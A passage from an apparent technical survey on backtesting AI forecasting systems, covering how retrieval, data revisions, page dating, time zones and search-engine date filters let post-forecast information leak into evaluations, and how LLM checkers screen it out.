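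The other method uses embeddings. A model converts the query and each document into lists of numbers, or vectors, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose the query is "UK GDP April 2026". An article headed "Britain's economy shrank in spring" may contain none of the four query words, and BM25 would then give it a score of 0. An embedding search would probably find it, since its meaning is close to the query's. But an embedding search may also rank an article on "UK GDP April 2025" almost as high as one on April 2026, because the two differ by a single digit. BM25 raises the score of the second article for containing "2026", which the first lacks. Forecasting questions depend heavily on exact names, dates and thresholds,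 so a system that uses only embeddings needs another way to check them.

Search rankings can also reveal information from after the forecast date. Suppose the name of a new virus appears in 20 of 20 million articles before that date and in 200,000 soon afterwards. Counting the later articles would lower the name's weight in the BM25 ranking formula from about 13.8 to 4.6. Wang and colleagues therefore count words only in documents captured before the forecast date.

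Tao and colleagues tested BM25 on their stored results. Gemini's final forecasts had a Brier score of 0.249 when it wrote up to three queries and read only what BM25 found, and 0.227 when it read everything collected so far. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test did not include an embedding search over the same documents. At most, the result suggests that a few keyword queries can miss useful evidence that is already in the collection.

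### Data series and their vintages

For questions about economic or financial data, the series itself is the most direct evidence. Murphy's agent can fetch series from FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and from Yahoo Finance. It receives past values along with a probability from a simple statistical model. For DBnomics, which collects series from many statistical agencies, the language model interpreted the raw numbers so poorly that the system submits the statistical model's probability directly.

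As a safeguard in backtests, Murphy's tools cut a data series off at the forecast date, but he notes that the cutoff applies to the date of the observation and doesn't guarantee the values that were available at the time. The series can still include figures that were first published after the forecast date or revised after it.

The delay can give away the answer. FRED labels a monthly or quarterly figure with the first day of its period, so second-quarter growth carries the date 1 April. For the UK GDP question, with its forecast date of 1 July 2026, a program that downloads data later and keeps everything dated before July would get these figures:

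| Figure | Date in the series | Known on 1 July | In data from mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in May | 1 May | Not yet public | 0.0% |
| Growth in June | 1 June | Not yet public | 0.3% |
| Growth in the second quarter | 1 April | Not yet public | 0.4% |

All three would pass the cutoff, and the last one is the outcome of the question.

Revisions cause problems even after a figure is published. A forecaster on 17 July would have seen May growth of 0.1%, but data downloaded after 13 August show zero. Statistical offices revise figures because late survey responses arrive, because they recalculate seasonal adjustments, and because they change their methods, which can alter decades of data at once.

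The correct data for a backtest are a vintage, the series as it stood on a given day. Let $x_\tau^{(v)}$ be the value for period $\tau$ in the data as they stood on day $v$, and let $r_\tau$ be the day on which that value first appeared. With $T$ as the day of the download, the two data sets are:

$$\text{cut by observation date: }\{x_\tau^{(T)}:\tau\le t_0\}\qquad\text{vintage: }\{x_\tau^{(t_0)}:r_\tau\le t_0\}$$

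A vintage is a data series as it stood on a past day. It has fewer values than the current series, and some of them differ because of later revisions. ALFRED, the archival version of FRED, stores vintages, which users can retrieve by date. Its coverage is best for US data. For the UK, the ONS publishes tables of successive GDP estimates, and a forecaster can also read the original dated bulletin.

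The base rate for a question that resolves on a first estimate should be calculated from the first published figure for each past quarter, and each of those figures comes from a different vintage. The earlier base rate of one quarter in nine for growth above 0.6% came from a single vintage of mostly revised figures. With revisions of the usual size, a quarter that now shows 0.7% could easily have been first published as 0.5%, and moving one quarter across the threshold would change the base rate to zero or two in nine.

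ForecastBench's data questions ask whether a series will be higher on some later date than on the forecast date. Each question includes the series' value from the day the question was written. That value may be out of date by the forecast date, so Murphy's tool fetches the value for the forecast date instead. This works well for a share price, but for a statistic published six weeks after the period it covers, it could supply a number that nobody had on the forecast date.

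Data providers adjust past market prices, even though the prices need no revision. If a share closes at $1,000 and the company later splits each share into ten, a price history downloaded after the split shows $100 for that day. A model asked whether the price will stay above $900 would then be given data in which the company seems to have already lost most of its value. Adjustments for dividends have a similar but smaller effect.

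### What the sources miss

Tao and colleagues investigated why the models forecast less accurately than the prediction markets. For each of the 111 cases in which the models' Brier score was worse than the market's by more than 0.1, they had Gemini look for a fact that would have improved the forecast. Public information missing from the models' evidence explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. Usually another search service had returned the missing fact, or no query had targeted it. Gemini had the outcomes when it made these judgments, so some facts may have seemed decisive only in hindsight. The low overlap between services still makes the general finding believable.

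Some information never appears in searchable text. One question was whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. Every search service returned projections of at most 46,000, while the market probability of a yes was 0.99. The album sold 61,000. In such cases, the signals were in sales trackers, streaming counts and data dashboards, which traders can watch but a text search does not reach. Access rules can also keep data out of reach. ACLED, a database of armed conflict, requires special permission to use its interface, so Murphy's agent has to answer questions about ACLED's figures from web search.

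Models that use search can forecast better than the market when the deciding fact appears as ordinary text. In another case, the question was whether a work's average review score on Metacritic would exceed 90. Scores above 90 appeared online the day after release, and the models raised their forecasts sharply while the market price stayed below 0.5.

Publishers' resistance to AI companies is a newer threat to coverage. In July 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites new to its service. The next month, Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive, the largest public archive of web pages, from saving most Reddit pages. Common Crawl's crawler obeys instructions from site owners, so CC-News gets no new pages from an outlet that blocks the crawler.

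These changes do not show how much evidence forecasters have lost. About 31% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had no page text, but this could be due to blocking, paywalls or the design of the services. Pages captured before a block usually stay in an archive, so the losses would mainly affect recent forecast dates, which tests of new models need. Anyone who builds an archive can check for blocks by counting monthly captures from each major outlet, since a block would cause a sudden drop to zero.

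## How a document is given a date

A backtest compares a page's date with the forecast date to decide whether a forecaster may read the page. Choosing the page's date is hard because a page has at least five. For example, ONS announced on 12 June that UK output fell in April 2026. A search engine might list the page that afternoon, an archive might save a copy two days later, and ONS might correct a table the following week. The backtest should use the date when the exact text being read became public, but computers often don't record it.

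| Date | Where a program reads it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened | The text itself | News of the event may come out weeks later |
| The text became public | Markup in the page, the visible date, the web address, a news feed or the site map (a site's list of its own pages) | Missing, lacking a time of day, or too old for the current text |
| The text last changed | Markup, the web server's "Last-Modified" header, a revision history | Some servers send a false recent date; the change may be trivial |
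| A search engine indexed the page | The engine's records or results list | The displayed date is an estimate and may mean something else |
| An archive captured the page | The archive's index | Later than publication, and missing for many pages |

### Reading a date from the page

Many publishers put dates in a part of the page that readers don't see. Google asks them to fill in two fields, "datePublished" and "dateModified", and to show readers a matching date. It also tells them not to enter the date of the event a story describes. Google (2019) warned publishers against "freshening" a page, or giving it a new date without adding new information.

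Freshening gives old text a new date, so a backtest excludes a page it could have used. New text under an old date is worse, because it leaks later information into the backtest. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a page that lists its last update as 2020 but mentions that Finland joined NATO in 2023.

Programs that extract dates try the most reliable places first. htmldate, a widely used free program, starts with the markup in the page's header. It then searches the rest of the page for elements that usually hold a date, and finally looks for dates in the text. In its extensive mode, it collects every possible date and picks the most probable. This finds dates on more pages, but it can easily pick the date of an event in the story instead of the document's own date.

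According to turbohtml's *From htmldate*, a guide for users switching between two such programs, htmldate found the true date on 89% of 200 news pages and turbohtml on 85%. The programs agreed on 91% of the pages, more than turbohtml got right, so they must have agreed on about a dozen pages without finding the true date. When two programs agree on a date, that is therefore only weak evidence that the date is correct, because both may be reading the same misleading date stamp.

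Incomplete and ambiguous dates also cause errors. If htmldate finds only a year but has to return a full date, it returns 1 January. If the forecast date is 1 July 2026, a page from November 2026 that shows only "2026" would then wrongly pass as earlier than the forecast date. The date 06/07/2026 means 7 June in American format and 6 July in British format, so a page with that date could fall on either side of the forecast date.

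Some news sites put the date in the web address. *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018) gives the example of a CNN address containing "2017/12/09". The crawler it describes reads dates from both the address and the page's markup, and keeps the earliest if they differ. That is reasonable for collecting pages about an event, but a backtest should use the latest plausible date, which is safer because an earlier date makes a page more likely to pass the date cutoff.

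When a page has no date, there is often no good substitute. *Twenty-Five Shades of Greycite* (2013), a study of how web pages describe themselves, found that dates were commonly missing from page metadata. News feeds contained dates, but not every site has a feed, and feeds don't last. A program can guess a missing site name from other articles on the same site, but not a missing date.

Web servers are little help in dating a document, because HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange pages, has a header for the last change but none for creation. Nelson's *Memento-Datetime is not Last-Modified* (2010) traces this to Unix file systems, which recorded when a file changed but not when it was created. Even the date of the last change is often wrong. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) reports that many servers are set up to send recent dates so that search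 engines will keep revisiting.

SalahEldeen and Nelson tried to date 1,200 pages without relying on the pages' text. They combined the server header, the first archived copy, Google's crawl date, links from other pages, and the first time anyone tweeted or shortened the address. This gave a date for 76% of the pages and the correct date for 33%. Their sample included videos, blog posts and the home pages of old websites, so the result isn't directly comparable with the later test on news pages. But it suggests that a program should read the page's own date when there is one.

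The date a search engine displays is also an estimate. Google calculates it from several signals and describes it as the date the page was "updated or published". A program that compares this date with the forecast date may therefore be using the publication date for one result and the modification date for the next. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Uses Many Signals To Know What & If To Show Dates* shows a single article with different dates in Google News and Google Search.

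### What a capture proves

An archive's capture date avoids most of these problems because, as with CC-News, it doesn't depend on the publisher. If $p$ is the time at which a text became public and $c$ the time at which a crawler saved it, then:

$$p \le c < t_0 \;\Rightarrow\; p < t_0$$

Testing by capture date never admits a page published too late, but it rejects any page published before $t_0$ and captured at or after it ($p < t_0 \le c$). Wang and colleagues use this test for FABench's stored collection.

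SalahEldeen and Nelson give three reasons for the losses. Archives miss many pages. In an earlier study, the share of pages with at least one archived copy ranged from 16% to 79%, depending on the sample. Crawlers also arrive late, with delays ranging from a few hours to more than a year. Some archives also hold back new copies for 6 to 12 months, which affects backtests with recent forecast dates.

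Late crawling removes the newest evidence first, which is often the evidence a forecaster would want most. If a crawler usually takes three days to reach a site, the archive will lack most of what that site published in the three days before the forecast date.

A capture proves only that the text in the saved copy was public when it was saved. If an archive saved a page in May and the publisher rewrote it in August, the May capture can't be used to date the August text, even though the address is the same. A program must therefore read the saved copy rather than just use the archive to date the live page.

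The program must also use the date a page was captured rather than the date its file was last modified. Archives often add a banner to their copies, and Nelson describes an archive that rewords its banner in 2010 on a page it captured in 2008. The modification date changes to 2010, but the capture date correctly stays at 2008. When one archive copies a page from another, the new file also has a later date than the capture.

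*HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson, 2013) describes Memento, a standard that lets a program request an archived page as it was at a chosen time. According to http.dev, the archive returns the closest copy it has. If it has copies from 20 June and 2 July, a request for 1 July would return the July copy, which is too late, although the June copy would have been admissible. The program has to check the capture date of the copy it receives and request an earlier one if necessary.

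A page that an archive captured too late can sometimes still be used if the archive also saved the headers that the original server sent. *Original Header Replay Considered Coherent* (2015) discusses whether an image that an archive captured on 29 April 2015 was already online the day before. The archive had replaced the original modification date with its own, so the best answer was "maybe". With the original header, the answer could have been yes, but that would mean trusting the server's date again, which the capture date was supposed to avoid.

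### Half an hour after midnight

A page with a correct local date can still be admitted after the forecast date because of time zones. FABench's forecast date is the start of 1 July 2026 in UTC, the reference time for the world's clocks. New York is four hours behind UTC in summer, so if a company there issues a press release at 20:30 on 30 June, the release is correctly dated 30 June but comes out at 00:30 UTC on 1 July, half an hour after the forecast date begins.

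In Google's recommended format, this release's timestamp would be 2026-06-30T20:30:00-04:00. A program that converts it to UTC gets 00:30 on 1 July and rejects the page, but one that keeps only the date gets 30 June and accepts it. The page also gets through if the publisher omits the time of day, as Google allows. If the publisher gives the time but not the time zone, and the program assumes UTC, the release appears to have come out three and a half hours before the forecast date.

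The same error can also exclude evidence that a forecaster may use. A release issued in Tokyo at 08:30 on 1 July came out at 23:30 UTC on 30 June, but a test that looks only at the local date would reject it.

Publishers don't always adjust timestamps to the correct time zone, which is one reason Google (2019) gives for not relying on markup alone. SalahEldeen and Nelson note that if a page shows no time zone, its time could be that of the web server, the crawler or archive, or Greenwich Mean Time.

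Across all time zones, 30 June begins at 10:00 UTC on 29 June and ends at 12:00 UTC on 1 July. A page that shows only "30 June" could have been published at any point in those 50 hours. If the forecast date is 1 July at 00:00 UTC, a page that shows a date but no time is certain to predate it only if the page is dated 29 June or earlier.

This rule discards a day of evidence. It would keep the Investment Week article from the morning of 30 June only because the page also shows a time. A few hours rarely matter, but they can matter a lot on an American election night, when a page with that day's date may already report the winner.

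### Two agents check the dates of 500 events

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for forecasting markets, weather, electricity demand and Polymarket questions. Its retrieval agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Google search, writes a short description of each event and attaches a date, and the forecaster sees these instead of whole pages. Forty-seven specialists checked 500 dated events, 100 from each of five fields, to measure how often automatically assigned dates leak.

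| | Dates from retrieval | Dates after fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with later information | 43 (8.6%) | 8 (1.6%) |
| Dates that match the true first release | 305 (61%) | 405 (81%) |

Two agents do the fact-checking, one built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other on Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each receives the description and the proposed date, then works as follows:

1. It searches the web to check the details, and rejects the event if any are false.
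2. It works out when the latest detail in the description became public.
3. It returns that date, whether or not it matches the proposed one.

LEAF keeps the event only if both agents judge it true and return the same date. If detail $j$ became public on day $r_j$, the date of the whole description is the latest of these days, $\max_j r_j$, so a single late detail makes the description inadmissible.

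One question, with a forecast date of 17 June 2025, asked whether Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, would be the first leader out of power that year under Polymarket's rules. The retrieval agent had dated one item 13 June, although it described Ishiba's resignation in September and the market settling on him. A model's forecast was 92% with this item and 0% without it. The fact-checking agent dated the item's latest detail to 7 September, after the forecast date, so the item was excluded.

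In five of the eight remaining leaks, the late detail came out only one day after the agreed date. These errors arose because a description can combine several sources. A description of an event in New York included an attendance figure from a press release issued the next day. Another, dated 17 March 2026, gave the temperature in San Francisco around midnight, which the weather service first published at 02:00 on 18 March. Weather and electricity bulletins also appear daily with similar wording, so it is easy to attribute a sentence to the previous day's edition. Four of the five one-day leaks were in electricity and one in weather.

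The other three gaps were 5, 14 and 24 days. In the longest, a description from July 2025 said the US government had approved sales of certain AI chips to China, but the government did not issue the export licenses until August.

After fact-checking, 95 of the 500 dates were still wrong, 54 of them in electricity, but only eight descriptions leaked information about the future. The other 87 dates were presumably too late, which only delays the evidence. Fact-checking also removed between 24% (weather) and 73% (commodities) of the retrieved events. Specialists examined 40 of the discarded events and found none that was both true and correctly dated at retrieval. Because the sample was only 40, up to about 7% of all discarded events could still have been both.

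The 8.6% figure may understate how often raw retrieval leaks. Tan and colleagues measured the eight remaining leaks against the date both agents had agreed on, so the 500 events seem to be ones that survived the check, and the discarded events probably had worse dates. The agents are also not fully independent of the retrieval step, since Gemini 3.1 Pro both finds the events and helps check them.

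Tan and colleagues consider a one-day error negligible for forecasts three or seven days ahead. That seems too lenient, since one day is a third of a three-day forecast. LEAF also includes one-day stock forecasts, although none of the eight leaks involved them.

Small error rates also add up when a forecaster reads many items. If each description has an independent 1.6% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among 100 descriptions is $1 - 0.984^{100}$, or about 80%. Most of these leaks would be harmless details, such as an attendance figure. Excluding evidence from the last day before the forecast date, as the time-zone rule does for bare dates, would probably also have prevented the five one-day leaks.

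## How later information gets past date filters

Researchers can rely on a search engine to date pages for a backtest. Adding "before:2021-11-18" to a Google query, for example, limits the results to pages that Google dates before that day. Halawi and colleagues used date limits of this kind, and El Lahib and colleagues report that most backtests did too.

In the notation of Tao and colleagues, slightly adapted, a filtered search on a later day $T$ returns

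$$E = \{\, d \in S_T(Q, W_T) : \text{date}(d) < t_0 \,\}$$

Here $W_T$ is the web on day $T$, $S_T(Q, W_T)$ is the set of pages the engine finds for queries $Q$ that day, and $\text{date}(d)$ is the date the engine gives to page $d$. A forecaster searching just before the forecast date would have received $S_{t_0}(Q, W_{t_0})$ instead. Only the condition on the right of the formula refers to the past. The text of each page and the ranking both come from day $T$, so later information can get through the filter even when every publication date is correct.

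### New text under an old date

The simplest leak comes from a page that its publisher keeps updating. El Lahib and colleagues searched for evidence on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024, with 11 November 2021 as the forecast date. The filtered search returned a database of missile launches from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank. The database first appeared in 2017, so it was reasonable to give it an early date, but when the search was run it listed launches up to 2023. Sports pages can change much faster. Tao and colleagues describe game previews that later become reports of the result but keep their early date.

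The content around an article can reveal later information even if the article itself hasn't changed. For the same missile question, the search returned a 2016 article from the Cipher Brief, a national security site. The article contained nothing from after the forecast date, but a list of related articles beside it included a summary about a missile launch in December 2023, which answers the question. A program that keeps only the main text of a page would have removed this leak, but not the one in the database. Paleka and colleagues list comments and advertisements as other page elements that bring in current information.

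A model may see later information without opening a page, because search results include short extracts (snippets), which the engine usually takes from its latest copy of each page. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", a Japanese organization of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January through September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024, but its snippet was about the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October. Replacing each page with an archived copy would not help if the model had already read the snippet.

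Some pages also show a false date. The page mentioned earlier, which is marked as last updated in 2020 but refers to Finland joining NATO in 2023, appeared in the search results for a question on whether NATO would gain a member before 2024. Its address is that of the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker of candidates in the 2020 US election. A pipeline that double-checks the search engine by reading each page's own date would still accept this page.

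Wrong dates are fairly common. In Tao and colleagues' collection, 6.7% of the dated documents were dated later than the moment they were retrieved, typically because a preview of an event carried the event's date. Unlike the date on the NATO page, these dates only cause a filter to exclude evidence.

These four pathways are demonstrated, because the retrieved text contains facts that anyone can confirm came after the forecast date. The evidence for the next two pathways is less direct.

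### Telling omissions

A later summary can reveal an outcome by not mentioning an event. The audit by El Lahib and colleagues included a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, with a forecast date of 7 October 2021. The filtered search returned a CNN timeline of US-Iran conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentioned no war, so a reader who trusts it can conclude that the answer is no.

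The filter clearly failed here, since the timeline's URL contains "2025/06" and even a crude check would have caught it. El Lahib and colleagues argue that a forecasting model could reason from the omission, but they did not test whether one does. An omission is informative only if the source would surely have mentioned the event, which is true of a detailed timeline but not of most news articles. Omissions are also harder to screen for than stated facts, because the page need not mention the outcome at all.

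### Rankings shaped by later events

Search results can reflect later events even if every page in them is old and unchanged. Suppose half of the articles published before an election predict that one candidate will win, and half predict the other. After the election, people link to the articles that turned out to be right, and those articles rise in the rankings. A model that reads the top ten results then gets mostly correct predictions, and checking the articles' dates and text would not reveal the problem.

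Paleka and colleagues looked for traces of this in filtered searches:

| Search | Date limit | What ranked high | Later event |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jan 6" | Before 2020 | An article on how the Electoral College works | Attack on the US Capitol, January 2021 |
| "wuhan" | Before December 2018 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology | COVID-19 pandemic |
| "October 7" | Before 2022 | Articles on conflict in the Middle East | Hamas attack on Israel, October 2023 |
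| "Yamal" | First half of 2022 | A forum discussion of a 14-year-old footballer | Lamine Yamal's rise to fame |

The top result for "jan 6" was clearly a leak, because it had a wrong date. The other results are only suggestive. Paleka and colleagues call the ranking effect a strong hypothesis, and they could not compare their results with the same searches run at the time. Some of the results also have explanations that don't involve a leak. By US law, Congress counts the electoral votes on 6 January, so an article on the Electoral College was relevant to that date long before 2021. The Wuhan institute had recently opened China's first laboratory at the highest biosafety level, which would have given it some prominence in 2018.

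The results of the search for "Yamal" are harder to explain without later information. Yamal is also a gas-producing region of Russia, and in early 2022 only followers of FC Barcelona's youth teams had heard of the footballer Lamine Yamal. A fan forum would probably not have ranked in the top five results without his later fame.

For comparison, Paleka and colleagues searched for "June 18" with the same date limit they used for "October 7". The results were ordinary and did not mention the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on June 18, 1815. This is some evidence that the engine does not always favor wars, but a battle from two centuries ago is a weak comparison for a recent attack with extensive online coverage. The searches also involved no forecasts, so they do not measure how much biased rankings raise a model's score.

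### An audit of 393 questions

El Lahib and colleagues measured how often date filters fail on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using the day each question opened as its forecast date. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question. The researchers ran the queries on Google with the "before:" filter and on DuckDuckGo with its date-range filter, and fetched about 100 pages per question from each. They collected 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for only 389 of the questions.

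An open model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged each page using the question, the correct answer, the forecast date and the page's text, and scored the worst leak it found from 0 to 4. The last two columns give the share of questions with at least one page at that score or higher.

| Score | Later information on the page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or nothing that bears on the question | | |
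| 1 | On the topic, but no help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or the answer to one part | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Pages with an informative omission could score at most 3. A program passed only the most relevant passages of long pages to the judge, so the judge may have missed leaks elsewhere in those pages.

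About a third of the individual pages from each engine contained some later information, but this can be as trivial as a copyright notice with a later year. Strong leaks were much rarer. On the questions that El Lahib and colleagues later used for forecasting, about five of the roughly 100 pages per question scored 3 or 4.

To check the judge model, two people scored 134 pages and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge gave the same score as they did on 76.1% of the pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same. Its quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. On score 4, the judge had an F1 of 0.82, a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers consulted these pages while improving the judge's instructions, so agreement on new pages could be somewhat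 lower.

False alarms matter more than these figures suggest, because a question counts as leaking if even one of its 100 pages does. Suppose the judge wrongly gave a score of 4 to one page in 200. If the errors were independent, the share of questions with at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or about 39%, which is almost as high as the rate for Google. A sample of 134 pages is too small to rule out such an error rate. The audit therefore needs other evidence to support it, and a later test by Tao and colleagues provides some.

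Leaks were more common for older forecast dates. The table gives the share of pages with any later information, by the year the question opened. The audit had no questions from 2024.

| Forecast date | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

The natural explanation is that pages collect more updates as time passes, but the questions also differ from year to year, so age may not explain the whole decline.

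### What the leaks do to scores

El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the end of its training data. They gave it different groups of the pages from Google:

| Pages shown | Pages per question | Mean Brier score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0, without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
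| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Without leaks, the model did barely better than always forecasting 0.5, which scores 0.25. With fewer than five strongly leaking pages per question, its mean score fell by more than half. Its median score was 0.014, so half of its forecasts were within about 12 percentage points of the outcome.

The model did slightly worse with only the pages that gave the answer. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the extra pages with a score of 3 confirmed the answer and kept the model from overreacting to a page it had misread. That is plausible, but a gap of 0.02 on 93 questions could also be chance.

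The experiment overstates the effect on a typical backtest, because each of the 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer. A rough correction is to assume that Brier scores improve by 0.134, the difference in score between clean and strongly leaking pages, on the 41% of questions with such a page on Google, and stay the same on the rest. The average score would then improve by about 0.055. The true figure could be higher, since questions with only strong hints would also improve somewhat, or lower, since the model saw the leaking pages without the clean ones around them. The estimate is still twice the gap between the best and worst of the four models that Tao and colleagues compared on live evidence.

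A forecaster that reads only some of the results still has a good chance of reading one that leaks later information. If five of 100 pages leak strongly and a system reads 15 at random, it has about a 56% chance of reading at least one of the five. The chance is probably higher for real systems, because they choose pages by relevance and a page that reports the outcome is very relevant.

Recent forecast dates do not offer much protection, because the share of leaking pages fell with newer dates but the share of questions with an exposed answer apparently did not. At the audit's average of 99 pages per question, the 22,400 Google pages for 2025 correspond to about 226 questions. At least 93 of those questions (41%) had a page that the judge scored 4, the same share as in the whole audit.

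Another limit, which El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge, is that gpt-oss-120b was both judge and forecaster. If it misreads a page as revealing the answer, it may make the same mistake when it forecasts. The judge also knew the correct answers, so it could have mistaken an old article with a lucky prediction for a leak. A collection of such articles would improve forecasts without containing any later information. A different judge would help with the shared misreadings, but if it knew the answers, it could still mistake lucky predictions for leaks.

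Forecasts made with the clean pages were no better than forecasts made with no pages, but this is poor evidence that retrieval without later information doesn't help. The clean group excluded every page with a relevant update, including pages whose original text would have been useful on the forecast date.

### Leaks within weeks

Tao and colleagues repeated the test under conditions that address some of these doubts. They took 60 of their questions from September 2026 for which they had recorded live search results, waited for the outcomes, and then reran two of the original queries for each question with each service's date filter. A model given the outcomes judged the results, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made the forecasts.

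| Results | Items with later information | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Same, without the filter | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 3% | 10% | | 0.224 |
| Tavily, filtered afterwards | 18% | 60% | 87% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered afterwards | 27% | 92% | 90% | 0.080 |
| Serper, filtered afterwards | 17% | 43% | 73% | 0.194 |

The live results serve as a control because they could not contain later information. The 10% in that row consists of false alarms and outcomes that were already public, such as a review score that had passed the threshold. The rates for filtered searches are far higher, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the leaks. This also supports the general finding of El Lahib and colleagues, although it does not validate their particular judge.

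Exa's date filter removed all results dated after the limit but kept undated ones, which made up 61% of what Exa returned. The filter did not reduce the number of exposed outcomes. Of Serper's results, 12% were still dated after the limit, and a simple program could have discarded these. Tavily shows no dates, so the cause of its leaks is unknown.

Gemini's score of 0.080 with Exa is suspiciously good, because no model using live evidence beat the market price at the last collection, which scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 settled questions. The improvements were statistically significant with Tavily and Exa but not with Serper. Most of the items that leaked later information were final sports scores, earnings releases and lists of product changes. Of the 60 questions, 44 were about sports and culture, and final scores spread across the web quickly, so questions on slower topics may leak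 less.

Alur and colleagues estimate that only about 1.65% of the AIA Forecaster's search results contained later information, which seems to contradict everything above. They illustrate the danger with a question about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A model forecasting as of July 2024 could search for "Google stock price analysis" and get an article that reports the outcome, even with a date limit on the search.

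The findings conflict in large part because the researchers counted different things. El Lahib and colleagues searched whole pages and included trivial additions, while Alur and colleagues checked snippets and the passages that the forecaster cited. The figure of about five strongly leaking pages in 100 is a closer comparison, but it comes from questions chosen because they leaked. Even a low leak rate per result also adds up across all the results for a question.

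### The disagreement over Brave

Developers disagree about whether Brave's date filter is good enough to use. Murphy found it "quite reliable" and made it BLF's first safeguard, before the check on each result. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) tried Brave in *FutureSim* and rejected it. Their benchmark replays the news from January to March 2026 day by day while agents update their forecasts on 330 questions.

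One of those questions was which country's skier would win silver in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. On the simulated date of 30 January, an agent searched for the favorites and limited the results to that month. Brave returned a page from a fan-written Olympics wiki with the date 9 January. The race took place on 8 February, but the page's snippet named all three medalists, including Emma Aicher of Germany in second place.

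This single case proves that Brave's filter can fail completely. Murphy's data give a rough failure rate. A second model, Grok 4.1 Fast, reviewed 2,272 search results from BLF's runs on questions with a forecast date in October 2025 and flagged 341 (15%) as containing information from after that date. Some flags were mistakes, and nobody checked them all by hand. The rate is lower than the 27% that El Lahib and colleagues found for Google on questions from 2025, but the judges, questions and definitions differ too much to rank the two engines.

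Neither team trusts the date filter alone, so they agree more than their choices suggest. Murphy keeps the filter because, without it, the system would have to fetch many more results, most of which the second check would discard. BLF's limit of ten steps also gives later information fewer chances to get through. An agent in FutureSim makes between 500 and more than 4,000 tool calls in a run, so even a rare failure would probably occur at least once. Goel and colleagues also want every model to search the same evidence, which a live search engine cannot guarantee.

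The filter makes sense for a developer who will check every result anyway and wants fewer to check. How much work it saves is unclear, because neither paper compares the same searches with and without the filter.

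## Screening live web pages for later information

The audit by El Lahib and colleagues found that date filters let through a lot of later information. To catch it, some developers add a second language model that checks the search results. In this setup, called screened search, the forecaster still searches the live web but receives only what passes the check.

The checking model can make two kinds of error. If it misses a leak, the forecaster's score may be too good. If it blocks a clean page, the forecaster loses evidence that was available on the forecast date. Recall is the share of leaks that the checker catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real leaks. Four systems make this check in different ways:

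| System | What the checker receives | When it checks | Pages of unclear date |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | Forecast date and search results | Before the forecaster reads them | Usually pass |
| AIA Forecaster | Question, answer, forecast and reasoning | After the forecast | Not blocked |
| Agentic Time Machine | Question, answer, forecast date and results | Before the forecaster reads them | Pass |
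| FABench | Forecast date and page | Before the forecaster reads it | Withheld |

### Four layers in BLF

Murphy protects BLF's backtests with four layers:

1. Brave limits the search to pages it dates before the forecast date.
2. Gemini 3 Flash reads the text of each result and decides whether to keep or drop it.
3. The data tools return nothing dated after the forecast date.
4. The program refuses to open addresses that might show the outcome.

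For the second layer, the program removes the page ages supplied by the search engine so that the model judges only the text. The prompt contains the forecast date and the results, but neither the question nor the answer. The model must drop a whole result if any part of it describes something that happened after the forecast date. Tense can be a clue, because if a climb was scheduled for after that date, a page that describes it as completed must have been written later.

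Later information can still get through in two ways. The program keeps any search result that the model's reply doesn't mention. Murphy's pseudocode applies the check only to web searches, so when the agent opens an address directly, only the list of blocked addresses protects the backtest. In the run about the name "Gulf of America", the agent opened a page on WorldAtlas, the site the question was about. If the tool fetched the live page, that page could have shown whether the site had changed the name.

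In Murphy's audit, Grok 4.1 Fast flagged 341 of 2,272 search results. The filter had dropped 320 of those 341, a recall of 94%. The other 21 made up 1.5% of the 1,375 results it kept.

The filter also dropped 577 results that Grok had labeled clean, 30% of all the clean ones, so its precision was only 36%. One of the 577 was a page about the usual weather in Dijon, which Gemini misclassified as later information because it contained the question of what the weather was like in June 2025.

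In one case, Grok mistakenly flagged an old page about Ethiopia that linked to a newer report but whose own text contained nothing new. Mistakes like this make the 1.5% figure too high, while leaks that both models missed make it too low.

### Judging leaks after the forecast

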